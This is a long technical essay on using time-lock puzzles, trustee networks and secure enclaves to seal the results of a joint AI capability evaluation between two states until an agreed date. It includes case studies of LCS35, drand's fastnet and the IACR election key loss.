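Choudhuri and colleagues object to the two-enclave protocol of Pass and colleagues because the cheater can choose when to stop and so make the honest party wait minutes or hours longer. A few extra hours would hardly matter for a page that both states have agreed not to read for a month, but an extra month might.

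### When the enclave stops before sealing

If State A cuts the power during the test, the enclave produces no page to lock, and neither trustees nor logs can recover one, so State B gets no result. The signed notice and approvals from steps 3 and 4 still show that both inputs had arrived and both states had agreed to start, so State A cannot claim that State B's test never arrived.

The enclave could reduce the loss by locking and posting its results in instalments. Suppose the test has 500 questions in random order and the enclave posts a sealed score after every 50. If State A stopped the test after 200 questions, State B could still read four scores on day 30. For a model that gets half the questions right, an estimate from 200 questions would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the full test. The order has to be random because, if the easy questions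 came first, a model might do well on those and then fail the hard ones. State A would also see when each instalment left, so the enclave should send them at fixed times.

Code inside the enclave can also stop the test. State A cannot read the model's answers during the test, but the code that runs the model can, and some of that code may be hidden from State B. State A could program it to crash whenever the model answered too many hacking questions correctly. The failure would then depend on the result, even though State A had not seen it. State B could likewise program its grading code to crash if the score were lower than it wanted.

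Schnabl and colleagues run the model and the test code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the enclave, so that neither can interfere with the main program. For a timed release, the main program should also survive any crash in the sandbox. It could count unanswered questions separately, seal whatever score it had and record the crash on the page. Trask and colleagues speculate that a future enclave could halt as soon as a model tampered with its surroundings. Here, that would let State A's model cancel the release, though it would be a sensible precaution in most evaluations, so the enclave should halt the model but still seal a page.

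State A might also restart the enclave repeatedly and keep only the run it liked best. A run counter stored on State A's disk would not prevent this, because the host can restore an old copy of the file, as *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* warns. The protocol above needs no counter because it keeps the enclave's keys only in memory. After a restart, State B has to check a new attestation and send its test again, so it knows about every attempt. However, a genuine power failure also forces both states to start again.

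### Which lock to use

The states could use a puzzle, trustees or both. If either method should be enough to open the page, the enclave protects the same key with each one separately. If readers must complete both, the enclave splits the key and protects one part with each method.

| Lock | Opens early if | Fails to open if |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle set for 30 days | Someone has a faster machine than expected | Nobody keeps a computer working on it |
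| Trustees on day 30 | Enough trustees conspire | Too many trustees refuse or disappear |
| Either one: trustees on day 30 or a 60-day puzzle | Enough trustees conspire, or someone's machine is more than twice as fast as expected | The trustees fail and nobody solves the puzzle |
| Both: trustees on day 30 and a 30-day puzzle | Enough trustees conspire and someone has a faster machine than expected | The trustees fail or nobody solves the puzzle |

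The third option suits the running example best, because State B's main worry is that the page will never open. If the trustees do their job, both states read the page on day 30 and can abandon the puzzle. If State A persuades the trustees to stay silent, State B can still read the page on day 60, as long as it started squaring on day one. The puzzle has to take longer to solve than the trustees' delay, because otherwise a state with a slightly faster machine could read the page before the agreed date.

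The last option would make sense if both states feared early disclosure more than loss. However, it would let State A keep the page closed by stopping the trustees, which would defeat much of the protocol's purpose.

### What to seal

The page could contain a pass-or-fail result, a score, or a full report. A pass-or-fail result reveals the least about the model and the test, but the states have to agree on the pass mark in advance. It can also mislead, because if the pass mark is 60, scores of 59 and 5 both fail, and a change of one point can reverse the result.

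A full report would be the most informative, but it could reveal the secrets the enclave was meant to protect. From the transcripts, State A would learn State B's questions and could train its next model on them, and State B would learn how State A's model breaks into networks. Neither state could withdraw the transcripts after day 30.

Publishing a score with a little context is probably the best compromise. The Gemini pilot's design returns aggregate figures, and Schnabl and colleagues let only one aggregate result leave the enclave. The page could give the total score, the scores for a few broad types of attack, and the number of questions the model refused or failed to finish. It should leave out very detailed categories, because the score for a category with only one question reveals whether the model answered that question correctly.

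The states may want the transcripts if they later disagree about the score. The enclave could encrypt them with a separate key, give each state half of that key and post the ciphertext with the page. Either state could then block the release of the transcripts, but not of the score.

The page's length must not depend on the result, because encryption hides a message's contents but usually not its length. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), which uses timed release to seal voting instructions, defines security only for messages of equal length, and its scheme pads every message to a fixed size. If the enclave listed each successful attack without padding the page, State A could estimate the score on day one from the file's size. A page about a crashed run needs padding to the same length, so that State A cannot tell before day 30 whether the run crashed.

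## How far the promised delay can be trusted

The protocol works as agreed only if the results stay encrypted for 30 days and can then be decrypted. A puzzle fails if somebody does the repeated squaring much faster than its maker expected or finds a way around it. Trustees fail if too many of them become dishonest or go out of business. The best evidence on puzzles comes from one that was solved 15 years early.

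### LCS35

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science (LCS) celebrated its 35th birthday by sealing a time capsule. It planned to open the capsule after another 35 years, or sooner if somebody solved a puzzle called LCS35. Rivest built the puzzle with the method he had published with Shamir and Wagner. The puzzle had a modulus of about 2,048 bits, and solving it required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings.

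Rivest explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he chose the number of squarings by forecasting the speed of computers. He estimated that a Java program could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, or 94.6 billion in the first year. He expected speeds to rise by 22% a year until 2012, a factor of 13, and by 7.5% a year after that, another factor of five by 2034. At those speeds, 35 years of work came to about 80 trillion squarings.

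Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, came across the puzzle in 2015. According to WIRED's article *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, he ran the computation on one core of his home desktop day and night, except during holidays and power cuts. He used GMP, a free library for arithmetic on large numbers, instead of Java. He told only close friends, because anyone with a faster processor could have overtaken him. He finished on 15 April 2019. Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019) gives the computing time as three years and three months.

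A second group, Cryptophage, wrote to Rivest one day after Fabrot did. Its members used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure for a particular task. They finished on 10 May, after two months.

In his talk, Rivest said his estimate had been within a factor of two, since the puzzle had lasted 20 years instead of 35. That is generous, because the 20 years include the time before Fabrot started in 2015. In computing time, the estimate was too long by a factor of about 11 for Fabrot and about 210 for Cryptophage.

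Rivest's error was to underestimate how much faster each squaring would become, as MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports. He overestimated clock speeds. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* quotes his original forecast that processors would reach about 10 gigahertz by 2012, which desktop machines still had not done, mainly because of heat. Yet his growth rates imply only about 66,000 squarings a second by 2019, and Fabrot's core averaged nearly 780,000 because better software and processor design had more than made up for the slower clocks. Rivest told CSAIL, the laboratory's successor, that the basic challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken".

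### From squarings to days

Fabrot's core took three years and three months, or about 103 million seconds, which is about 1.3 microseconds per squaring. The FPGA took two months, or about 5.2 million seconds, which is about 65 nanoseconds per squaring, so it was about 20 times as fast. (A message on GMP's mailing list, *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*, gives the FPGA's time per squaring as 70 nanoseconds.)

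A lock set to take 30 days on Fabrot's processor would open in a day and a half on the FPGA, while one set to take 30 days on the FPGA would take Fabrot's processor 600 days. The running example assumed a million squarings a second, which is realistic for an ordinary computer. If State A had the FPGA, it could read the page in just under two days and would know the score during almost all of the negotiations.

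The FPGA was fast because it split up the work within each squaring, an approach that Rivest and colleagues had expected to help little. A chip can cut a 1,024-bit number into 64 pieces of 16 bits and multiply all the pairs of pieces at once. Adding up the products is slower because a carry may have to travel along the whole number, as it does when 999,999 turns into 1,000,000. Cryptophage used a method designed by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University. According to Jane Street, it gives each piece a spare bit to hold a carry, so the carry only has to reach the next piece. The chip then finds the remainder by adding up entries from a table of remainders calculated in advance.

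*Low-latency ASIC algorithms of modular squaring of large integers for VDF evaluation* (Mert, Öztürk and Savaş, 2022) describes circuits in which the longest chain of logic gates grows only with the logarithm of the modulus's length. Doubling the length adds a few gates to the chain instead of doubling it. The speed of squaring is still limited, because a signal takes time to pass through each gate and extra circuits cannot shorten the chain indefinitely.

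This kind of hardware is cheap to rent. Jane Street's engineer wrote that a $5,000 FPGA card rented for less than $3 an hour on Amazon's cloud. He estimated that his design, scaled up to fill such a card, would have solved LCS35 in a little over two months. At that speed and price, opening a lock set to take an ordinary processor 30 days would cost a little over $100.

Designing the circuits is harder. In 2019 the VDF Alliance, a group of blockchain organisations, held a contest to speed up squaring with a 1,024-bit modulus. A verifiable delay function, or VDF, is a calculation that takes many steps in sequence but gives a result others can check quickly. The first round cut the time per squaring from 50 nanoseconds to 28.6, according to Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019). Only two of the five teams that entered submitted a design that fully worked. Eric Pearson,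 who won the round, later reached 25.2 nanoseconds.

Ordinary processors are still much slower than Pearson's design. An Apple laptop with an M1 Pro chip takes about 440 nanoseconds per squaring at 1,024 bits, almost 18 times as long. At 2,048 bits it takes about 1.2 microseconds, which is barely faster than Fabrot's core.

A chip built only for squaring could be much faster than an FPGA. Supranational's *Evaluator ASIC Design* gives two nanoseconds per 2,048-bit squaring as a tentative target. That speed has not been measured, but a state that wants to keep a page secret from another state has to allow for a chip about that fast. The table shows how long each device would take to open a puzzle set for 30 days on each of the others.

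| Device | Set for a processor core | Set for the FPGA | Set for the custom chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor core (1.3 microseconds) | 30 days | 600 days | 53 years |
| FPGA of 2019 (65 nanoseconds) | 1.5 days | 30 days | 2.7 years |
| Custom chip, if it met its target (2 nanoseconds) | About an hour | 22 hours | 30 days |

The VDF Alliance sought to develop fast hardware in the open, so that no attacker would be far ahead of everyone else. Supranational's *About VDFs* gives a tenfold advantage as an example of the most a system should tolerate. The two states could apply the same idea by agreeing on one FPGA design and each buying several cards. This would remove the twentyfold gap between an ordinary computer and an FPGA, and leave only the risk that one state secretly has a better chip.

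### The successor puzzle

Rivest published a replacement, CSAIL2019, when the laboratory opened the capsule. It requires 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion) squarings, roughly 900 times as many as LCS35, and uses a longer modulus of 3,072 bits. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) gives an expected solution time of at least 15 years.

To finish in 15 years, a solver would have to average about 6.6 nanoseconds per squaring, which is ten times as fast as the FPGA that solved LCS35, and on a longer number. Solving would take almost 150 years at the FPGA's speed and nearly 3,000 at Fabrot's. Rivest's new estimate therefore allows for much faster hardware. His earlier one allowed for a 65-fold speedup over 35 years, but Fabrot's core was already about 260 times as fast as the Java program of 1999.

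ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that CSAIL also accepts solutions to shorter versions of the puzzle, from 2^28 squarings up to 2^55. The shortest would take a machine like Fabrot's several minutes. Anyone who solves one of the long versions shows the public how fast squaring has become. But a government with a secret chip has no reason to enter, so the published solutions show only that squaring is at least that fast.

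Rivest also arranged a backup for the new puzzle. If nobody has solved it by September 2033, the director of CSAIL will open the new capsule at a celebration in 2034. If CSAIL has no director by then, the president of MIT will choose someone to do it.

### Whether squaring has a shortcut

A faster chip shortens the delay by some factor, but a mathematical shortcut could remove it altogether. In 1993, before time-lock puzzles existed, Cai and colleagues proposed a test of the speed of powerful computers that assumed there was no such shortcut. Abram, Roy and Simkin write in *Time-Based Cryptography From Weaker Assumptions* that much of the field still depends on this assumption. Fabrot and Cryptophage both had an incentive to look for a shortcut, and both did all the squarings.

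Two proofs from 2020 also show that skipping steps is as hard as factoring for attackers restricted in certain ways. The proof by Katz and colleagues, described earlier, covers an attacker who sees the numbers but can combine them only by multiplying or inverting. Rotem and Segev's proof covers an attacker who can add as well as multiply but never sees the digits of the numbers. Neither proof implies the other. A real attacker is under neither restriction, so the proofs don't rule out an attack that combines addition with operations on the digits.

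Katz and colleagues also found that their argument depends on counting every multiplication. In a looser model, where the attacker only has to show how its final answer is built from the numbers it received, they showed that no such proof from factoring is possible unless factoring is easy. So the proofs make a clever rearrangement of the usual arithmetic unlikely to be faster, but most of the confidence in squaring still comes from the fact that many capable people have looked for a faster method and not found one.

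That kind of evidence becomes weaker as AI makes it easier to find shortcuts. ChatGPT proposed the method that made Ananth and Lin's quantum puzzle quick to generate, and a model that can help improve puzzles can presumably help attack them too. State A may have stronger models than the one it submits for testing. If one of them found a shortcut, State A would do best to keep it secret and read the page early, and State B would have no obvious way to notice.

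### Delay functions that failed

Squaring looks better beside newer alternatives. Abram and colleagues warn that many constructions in this field rest on new and poorly understood assumptions, and cite two such assumptions that cryptographers disproved in 2023.

MinRoot, a delay function intended for the blockchain Ethereum, repeatedly takes roots of numbers modulo a prime. Leurent and colleagues showed that the assumption behind its delay failed at the sizes its designers had proposed. Larger numbers or a more cautious estimate of the delay might fix a failure of this kind.

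Lai and Malavolta proposed a lattice-based calculation as an alternative to squaring, but Peikert and Tang showed that the assumption behind it fails asymptotically. The gap between the promised delay and the real one widens as the promised delay grows, so making the calculation longer does not solve the problem.

The 2023 failure matters to anyone who wants a lattice puzzle because it resists quantum computers. Mohammed and colleagues wrote in 2026 that suitable puzzles can rest on well-established lattice assumptions. Those assumptions concern whether an attacker can solve a problem in any reasonable amount of time. A timed lock also requires that adding processors can't speed up the honest solver's calculation, and that is the requirement that failed. Before using a lattice puzzle, the two states should ask for separate evidence on each requirement.

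Abram and colleagues construct a delay function that is secure if any existing candidate is secure, and may remain secure even if all of them fail. It needs only one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and the existence of some problem that many processors cannot solve much faster than a few. Nobody has to know which problem that is. But a delay function does not hide a message, so the states could not use this one alone to keep the evaluation results secret until the release date.

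The enclave could take a simpler precaution today by splitting the page's key into two parts, locking one with squaring and the other with the hash-based puzzle of Mahmoody and colleagues, and requiring both parts to open the page. State B would solve the two puzzles at the same time on separate machines, so the wait would not double. A shortcut for squaring would then reveal only one part of the key, which is useless without the other. The enclave would need hundreds of processor-hours to make the hash-based puzzle, and its designers would need to study the fastest hashing hardware as carefully as the fastest squaring hardware.

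### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could factor the modulus and open a squaring puzzle early, and the estimated size of such a computer has fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the number of qubits to fewer than a million, with a running time of less than a week. Such a machine could open a 30-day puzzle more than three weeks early.

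In one respect, quantum computers threaten timed release less than they threaten ordinary encryption. Someone who records an ordinary encrypted message today can keep it and read it when quantum computers arrive, perhaps in ten years. But both states will receive the page on day 30, so a quantum computer would upset the schedule only if it existed before then. With a 20-year lock, there is a serious possibility that one will exist before the release date.

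The trustees' lock is also vulnerable to quantum computers. The drand project acknowledges that its encryption is not quantum-resistant and that no widespread quantum-resistant replacement exists for this type of scheme. A successful attack on drand would do more damage than an attack on one puzzle. If each puzzle has its own modulus, an attacker must factor the moduli one at a time, but drand uses the same public key for every round, so an attacker who computed the master secret from it could open every message locked to any future round.

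Requiring both a squaring puzzle and drand does little against a quantum computer that can break either one. Replacing the squaring puzzle with a hash-based one, whose security does not depend on factoring, would help more.

### Who knows the factors

Anyone who already knows the factors of the modulus can skip the delay without a quantum computer. Rivest could have computed the answer to LCS35 at any time, but this did not matter because he wanted the puzzle to last.

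In a joint evaluation, the enclave erases the primes, but State B cannot rule out that State A has found a way to read the enclave's memory or predict the random numbers it uses to generate the primes. Either would let State A open the puzzle early, even if the mathematics is sound. Boneh and Naor's proof does not exclude this, because it shows only that the puzzle will open by a certain time, not that it will stay closed until then.

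Abram and colleagues avoid secret factors by building time-lock puzzles from class groups, so no trusted party has to set them up. A class group is a collection of elements that can be multiplied together, and anyone can define one from a public number. The squaring shortcut requires knowing how many elements the group has, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute that for a large class group on an ordinary computer.

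If nobody has a shortcut, the puzzle's maker doesn't have one either, so someone has to do the slow work once in advance. They pick a public element g, square it t times and publish the result, h = g^(2^t). To make a puzzle, the enclave picks a random number r, publishes u = g^r, and uses h^r to mask the key. The solver, who does not know r, applies t squarings to u and gets u^(2^t) = g^(r × 2^t) = h^r. The enclave can make any number of puzzles from the same g and h, and needs only two exponentiations for each.

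The first calculation takes about as long as solving a puzzle, so the states would have to start a month or more before the evaluation. They would not have to repeat each other's work, because Pietrzak and Wesolowski each found a way in 2018 to prove quickly that a long chain of squarings is correct. Class groups remove the risk of a stolen factorisation, but not of a stolen r, so a broken enclave could still leak the key. Class groups are also vulnerable to quantum computers, which could calculate the size of the group.

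### Tying the delay to a physical object

Sayadi and colleagues try to avoid relying on hardware forecasts or number theory by tying their July 2026 physical puzzles to one chip. The measured delays of their FPGA prototype closely matched the predicted ones. The same input can produce slightly different responses, so the design also has to tolerate errors.

Tests of the prototype covered only timing and error correction. Sayadi and colleagues don't claim the chip can withstand an attacker who trains a machine-learning model to imitate it, and they point out that such attacks have broken many earlier chips of this type. If State A had a working imitation, it could run as many copies as it wanted and search in parallel.

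CaSCaDE, an earlier scheme that Sayadi and colleagues describe, uses the speed of light instead of squaring to set the delay. Its participants pass messages across a satellite network, and each message takes a minimum time to travel, however fast their computers are. This makes the delay more dependable than squaring does, but the scheme again relies on other people. Many separate machines have to keep cooperating until the delay is over, and if enough of their operators stopped, the page would stay locked.

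### What trustees do better

A beacon such as drand publishes its rounds on a fixed schedule, so setting the delay doesn't require a forecast of computing speed. Both State A and State B can open the page within seconds of noon on day 30, even if State A has a faster chip and State B does nothing for the first three weeks.

A trustee network's timing is exact only if enough trustees are honest, since a dishonest group large enough to meet the decryption threshold could release the results immediately instead of after a month. With repeated squaring, an error in the forecast of computing speed usually shortens or lengthens the delay by some factor. A trustee network can run perfectly for years and then fail completely, and its past accuracy is weak evidence of how it would respond to government pressure.

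Institutions can also change and forget during a long delay. The laboratory that set the puzzle merged into CSAIL in 2003. When Fabrot wrote to MIT in 2019, CSAIL's director had not known about the puzzle. Fabrot's solution was still correct, because it did not depend on anyone at MIT remembering the puzzle. If the laboratory had instead promised to publish a key, someone would have had to keep the key safe through the merger and remember what it was for.

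### Delays that each method can support

Squaring puzzles are most useful for delays of a few hours to a few days, where both sides can tolerate a large error. Such a delay is enough to prevent a late abort, because State A must be unable to read the page only until the public logs have copies, which should take minutes. A puzzle set for 30 days on the FPGA would still take State A 22 hours to solve if it secretly owned the two-nanosecond chip.

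A puzzle alone is a poor way to schedule a disclosure for day 30. Suppose the states assume that neither has a chip more than ten times as fast as the FPGA. To keep the page closed until day 30, they would have to set a puzzle that takes the FPGA 300 days. If neither actually had a faster chip, both would wait 300 days.

But that would be acceptable for a backup. If the protocol's 60-day backup puzzle were set for an ordinary processor, the FPGA would open it in three days, long before the trustees published their key. A 300-day backup set for the FPGA would be better. State B would have to run its card for most of a year if the trustees failed, but State A could not rely on the trustees' silence to keep the page closed forever.

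For the release date itself, trustees are the better choice for delays from minutes up to perhaps two or three years. Drand's current network began in 2023, so a longer lock would depend on it running for longer than it has so far. Its operators would also have to find funding for the whole period, and the threat from quantum computers would grow each year.

Physical puzzles might eventually work for delays of years between people who trust whoever keeps the chip, but two rival states should not yet use them for a delay of any length.

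For delays of decades, none of these methods is reliable by itself. The LCS35 forecast overestimated the solving time by a factor of 11 for a hobbyist and more than 200 for a team with special hardware, and few trustees can promise to exist in 35 years. Anyone who needs such a delay should probably follow Rivest's CSAIL2019 and combine a puzzle that leaves ample room for faster machines with an institution that will open the capsule if nobody solves it.

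## Early disclosure and permanent loss

A timed release can fail by accident in two opposite ways. In an early disclosure, somebody reads the page before day 30. This may happen because a trustee emails a key to the wrong person. In a permanent loss, nobody can ever read the page, perhaps because a trustee threw away the laptop that held a key. It is hard to guard against both, because keeping extra copies of a key makes a leak more likely, while requiring readers to have more keys raises the chance that one will be missing.

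### Choosing a threshold

Suppose three trustees hold shares of the key to the page. During the 30 days, each has a 5% chance of losing its share and a 5% chance of leaking it, independently of the other trustees.

If readers need all three shares, losing any one of them makes the page permanently unreadable. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Early disclosure would take three separate leaks, which have a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

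If any two shares are enough, the page is lost only when at least two trustees lose theirs. The chance that exactly two do so is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the chance that all three do is 0.0125%, which makes 0.725% in total. By the same calculation, the chance of early disclosure is also 0.725%. Lowering the threshold from three to two therefore divides the chance of loss by about 20 and multiplies the chance of early disclosure by 58.

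| Shares needed | Permanent loss | Early disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 5% |
| One of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Three of three, each with a backup | 0.75% | 0.09% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

On these figures, requiring all three shares is better than requiring two only if an early disclosure would be more than 19 times as harmful as a permanent loss.

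In the row with backups, each trustee keeps a second copy of its share somewhere else, with the same 5% risks. A trustee then loses its share only if both copies are lost (0.25%), but leaks it if either copy leaks (9.75%). Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira warn in *REACTIVE*, a paper on trustees in electronic elections, that backups create new opportunities to steal a key. Even so, three of three with backups has almost the same risk of loss as two of three and about an eighth of the risk of early disclosure. But a trustee who refuses to use either copy still blocks the release.

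### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, needed all three of its trustees to decrypt the tally of its 2025 election, because each held part of the key. Members voted for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November, using Helios, an online system that encrypts votes. Two trustees uploaded what was needed for decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* quotes the association's statement, which called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could count the votes, so the association held the election again from 21 November to 20 December.

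The association had chosen the strict rule so that no two trustees could collude to read people's votes. As heise online's *WTF* observes, the association seems to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. For the rerun, it let any two of the three trustees decrypt the result and gave them clearer written procedures. Yung resigned as a trustee.

A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that the new rule allows two trustees to collude, which the old rule prevented. Another reader recommended requiring three of five keys. That would prevent any two trustees from colluding and tolerate two lost keys, but the IACR would have to find two more trustees.

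Benaloh and colleagues had already noted that, with the simple method of key generation that Helios uses, one missing key is enough to stop the count. They also describe an easy remedy for three trustees sitting around a table. Each gives a copy of its key to the person on its left, so that any two trustees together hold all three keys.

The association lost about five weeks, but it could ask its members to vote again. State B cannot repeat the evaluation unless State A agrees. State B would also have more reason to doubt a claim that a key was lost. Helios's public page showed which trustee's contribution was missing, but no such record can show whether a trustee has lost a key or is pretending.

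### When trustees fail together

The percentages in the table come from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the trustees fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance of some event that makes every trustee lose its share at once, the risk of permanent loss rises from 0.725% to 1.7% for two of three, and from 0.12% to 1.1% for three of five. For a network with drand's 2023 arrangement, in which any 12 of 22 servers could sign, the risk rises from about two in a billion to 1%. With more than a handful of trustees, the risk depends far more on the chance of a common failure than on the number of trustees.

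Pressure from a state is one such common cause. State A would approach as many trustees as it needed, beginning with those that have staff or money within its reach, and a single court order might bind several trustees in one country. One trustee's decision may also affect another's. If the threshold is three of five and two trustees have already given their shares to State A, the third may feel that holding out is pointless.

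Trustees often have the same equipment too. Benaloh and colleagues studied key handling in real elections and found that trustees rarely have their own software or the expertise to check what they are given. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens operated devices with pre-installed software. The devices needed a trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept them in safes, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. The cryptography required several trustees, but a thief might have needed only the contents of the safes. Swiss Post has more varied software, with four different operating systems on its four key-holding machines, but the teams that run them all seem to answer to Swiss Post.

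A flaw in drand's software shows how a fault shared by the servers can defeat a threshold. Each server accepts commands from its own operator and messages from the other servers. Version 2, released in June 2024, handled both through the same connection, so one operator could give commands to another operator's server. A single rogue operator could have run repeated resharings, accepting the new terms on everyone else's behalf, removing servers and lowering the threshold. Eventually its own servers would have been enough to recover the group's secret key, although the network was designed to require a majority.

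A member of the League of Entropy reported the flaw on 18 February 2025, while writing a separate version of the software in another programming language. The developers issued a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the flaw on any major drand network, because an attack would have been immediately obvious to many people. That is plausible, since operators would probably notice their servers dropping out of the group. But the flaw had been there for eight months, despite a review of every line and an audit of the cryptography. McClurg blames the size of the rewrite, which reviewers had to read as a 70,000-line change.

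Common faults also affect enclaves. Research in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the protections of current enclaves. State A has that access if it hosts the evaluation. If it could read the page before the enclave locked it, no threshold would keep the result secret from State A, which could cut the power if it disliked what it saw. This is a strong argument for a neutral host, or at least for inspectors in the room until the page reaches the public logs. Hardware security modules, devices built to guard keys, have stronger physical protection, according to Benaloh and colleagues, but are expensive and complicated to operate.

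### The closure of fastnet

Trustees can also cause permanent loss through an orderly decision made in public. The League of Entropy launched fastnet, its first main network suitable for timed encryption, on 1 March 2023. Later that month, drand (2023) suggested using it for sealed bids, disclosing software flaws and leaving a bitcoin key to one's heirs.

Within months, two outside teams found that fastnet's signatures did not follow a forthcoming technical standard. The software used the wrong label when it converted each round's number into a point on the curve. The network remained secure, but other programs that followed the standard could not verify its signatures. Romailler explains in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that leaving the fault in place would have deterred future users, while running a corrected network alongside the old one indefinitely would have increased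 the load on members' servers by 90%. The League voted to launch the replacement, quicknet, and to close fastnet after several months' notice.

Members would then delete their key shares, so messages locked to a later date could never be opened as intended. The League could not warn the affected users directly, because anyone can encrypt to a drand network without contacting it and the operators do not know who the users are. If someone had locked a bitcoin key until 2030 for their heirs and missed the announcement, the heirs would have been left with a file they could not use. The League originally planned to stop fastnet in December 2023, but a later notice, on the same blog as McClurg's post-mortem, gave users until 31 October 2024 to move.

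When a network closes, its members have to choose between early disclosure and permanent loss for every message still locked to it. If they delete their shares, those messages are lost. If they publish the master secret or sign all the remaining rounds in advance, the messages open early. If they keep their shares just in case, neglected keys accumulate and could be stolen. The League chose deletion, and drand states that members would do the same if the League itself shut down, leaving later messages unreadable until quantum computers can break the encryption.

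The wind-down also weakened the network while it was still running. The League planned to cut fastnet from 21 servers to 14 and lower its threshold from 11 to 8. It would then take only 8 servers, instead of 11, to open messages early, and only 7 server failures, instead of 11, to halt the network.

A 30-day lock would have been safe under that timetable if the states had checked for announcements before sealing the page. Locking extra copies of the key to later rounds protects against a short outage but not against a closure, because a closure ends all the later rounds.

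### A budget forecast that came out early

Ordinary scheduled publication also fails, often for more mundane reasons than cryptography does. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes an economic forecast with each government budget. On 26 November 2025, it was due to release the forecast when the chancellor finished her speech. She finished at 13:38, but the first reader had downloaded the forecast at 11:35, and the Reuters news agency was reporting its figures six minutes later.

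*Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the error to how the OBR had set up its website. A web developer had uploaded the file to what everyone involved believed was a private draft area. However, an option in the website's download software that lets people view documents in their browser made the file available to anyone who entered its exact address. The file's name was the same as the March forecast's except for the month. A computer, probably running an automated program, had been requesting that address about every minute, with breaks, since the previous afternoon.

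The first investigation counted 43 early downloads. The NCSC, using fuller logs, found at least 24,701. It also found 16 requests for the March forecast before its scheduled release, although nobody had raised an alarm at the time. It found no evidence of a hostile attack, help from an insider or anyone pressing the publish button too soon. The first investigation called the leak the "worst failure" in the OBR's 15 years, according to PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation*. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December.

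If the OBR had uploaded a time-locked file, the early visitors would have downloaded ciphertext. But timed encryption fits this case imperfectly, because the release was due when the chancellor finished her speech, not at a fixed time. A lock set for 13:30 would have opened eight minutes before she sat down. It would have been better for someone to publish a key when she finished.

### Why nobody can recall a sealed page

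The web developer renamed the forecast file at 12:07, which made it unavailable on the OBR's own site. By then, a delivery service that the OBR's web host used had copied it to servers around the world. The OBR tried to clear these copies, but the servers supplied another 1,869 full downloads, the last at 16:16. People who already had the file could also forward it to others.

A time-locked ciphertext spreads in the same way, and deleting it helps even less because the harm is still to come. Suppose State B discovers on day five that a mistake in the agreed program has put ten of its secret questions on the page. The ciphertext is already on public logs, and State A has its own copy. If one trustee held a key made for that page alone, the two states could ask it to destroy the key. With tlock, however, the key is a signature that the network will publish for all its users. Gailly and colleagues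 define timed encryption partly by the fact that, after the set time, even the person who encrypted a message cannot prevent others from reading it. This stops State A from suppressing a bad score, but it also stops both states from correcting an honest mistake.

The harm from an early disclosure also depends on which secret leaks. If the random key K for one page leaks, State A may learn its score on day ten and adjust its position in the negotiations. That is a serious breach of the agreement, but the harm ends once both states have read the page, and the next evaluation is unaffected. If a round's signature leaks early, every message locked to that round can be opened, and if the network's master secret leaks, so can everything that anyone has locked to any future round.

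Exposure of the master secret is also harder to repair. Resharing does not help, because it gives the servers new shares of the same secret. The states could seal their next page with another network, but this would not protect the pages already sealed, because they cannot be sure of finding and deleting every copy. If they had agreed on twelve monthly evaluations, each locked for a year, a thief who obtained the secret in the last month could read nearly all of them at once. If the thief kept quiet, the states might go on sealing pages that the thief could read.

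The evaluation protocol also encrypts K to each state's own public key, so a stranger with drand's master secret still could not read the page. The two states have the matching private keys, so they would need only the master secret to read it.

### Safeguards against both accidents

Adding a second lock, like changing a threshold, reduces one risk but increases the other. Suppose two separate groups of trustees each have a 0.725% chance of disclosing the results early and the same chance of losing their key. If either group's key opens the page, the risk of permanent loss falls to about 0.005%, but the risk of early disclosure doubles to 1.4%. If readers need both keys, the two figures are reversed.

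With three locks, any two of which open the page, both risks fall to about 0.016%. Putting all nine trustees into one group with a threshold of five would reduce each risk further, to 0.003%, if software faults are ignored. Separate locks are valuable mainly because a fault in one group's software does not affect the other groups, provided that they run different software. If each group has a 1% chance of a fault that exposes or destroys all its shares, the risk is about 1% for the single group of nine and about 0.09% for the three groups together.

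For the two states, the first lock could be drand, the second a group of trustees they appoint, and the third a long puzzle. The enclave would split K into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, and put one behind each lock. Normally drand and the trustees would both publish their keys on day 30, and nobody would need to solve the puzzle. If one of them failed to publish, the other's key and the solved puzzle would still open the page, though perhaps months late. Nobody could read the page early unless two locks failed, for example because drand or the trustees leaked a key and somebody solved the puzzle early on a much faster machine than expected.

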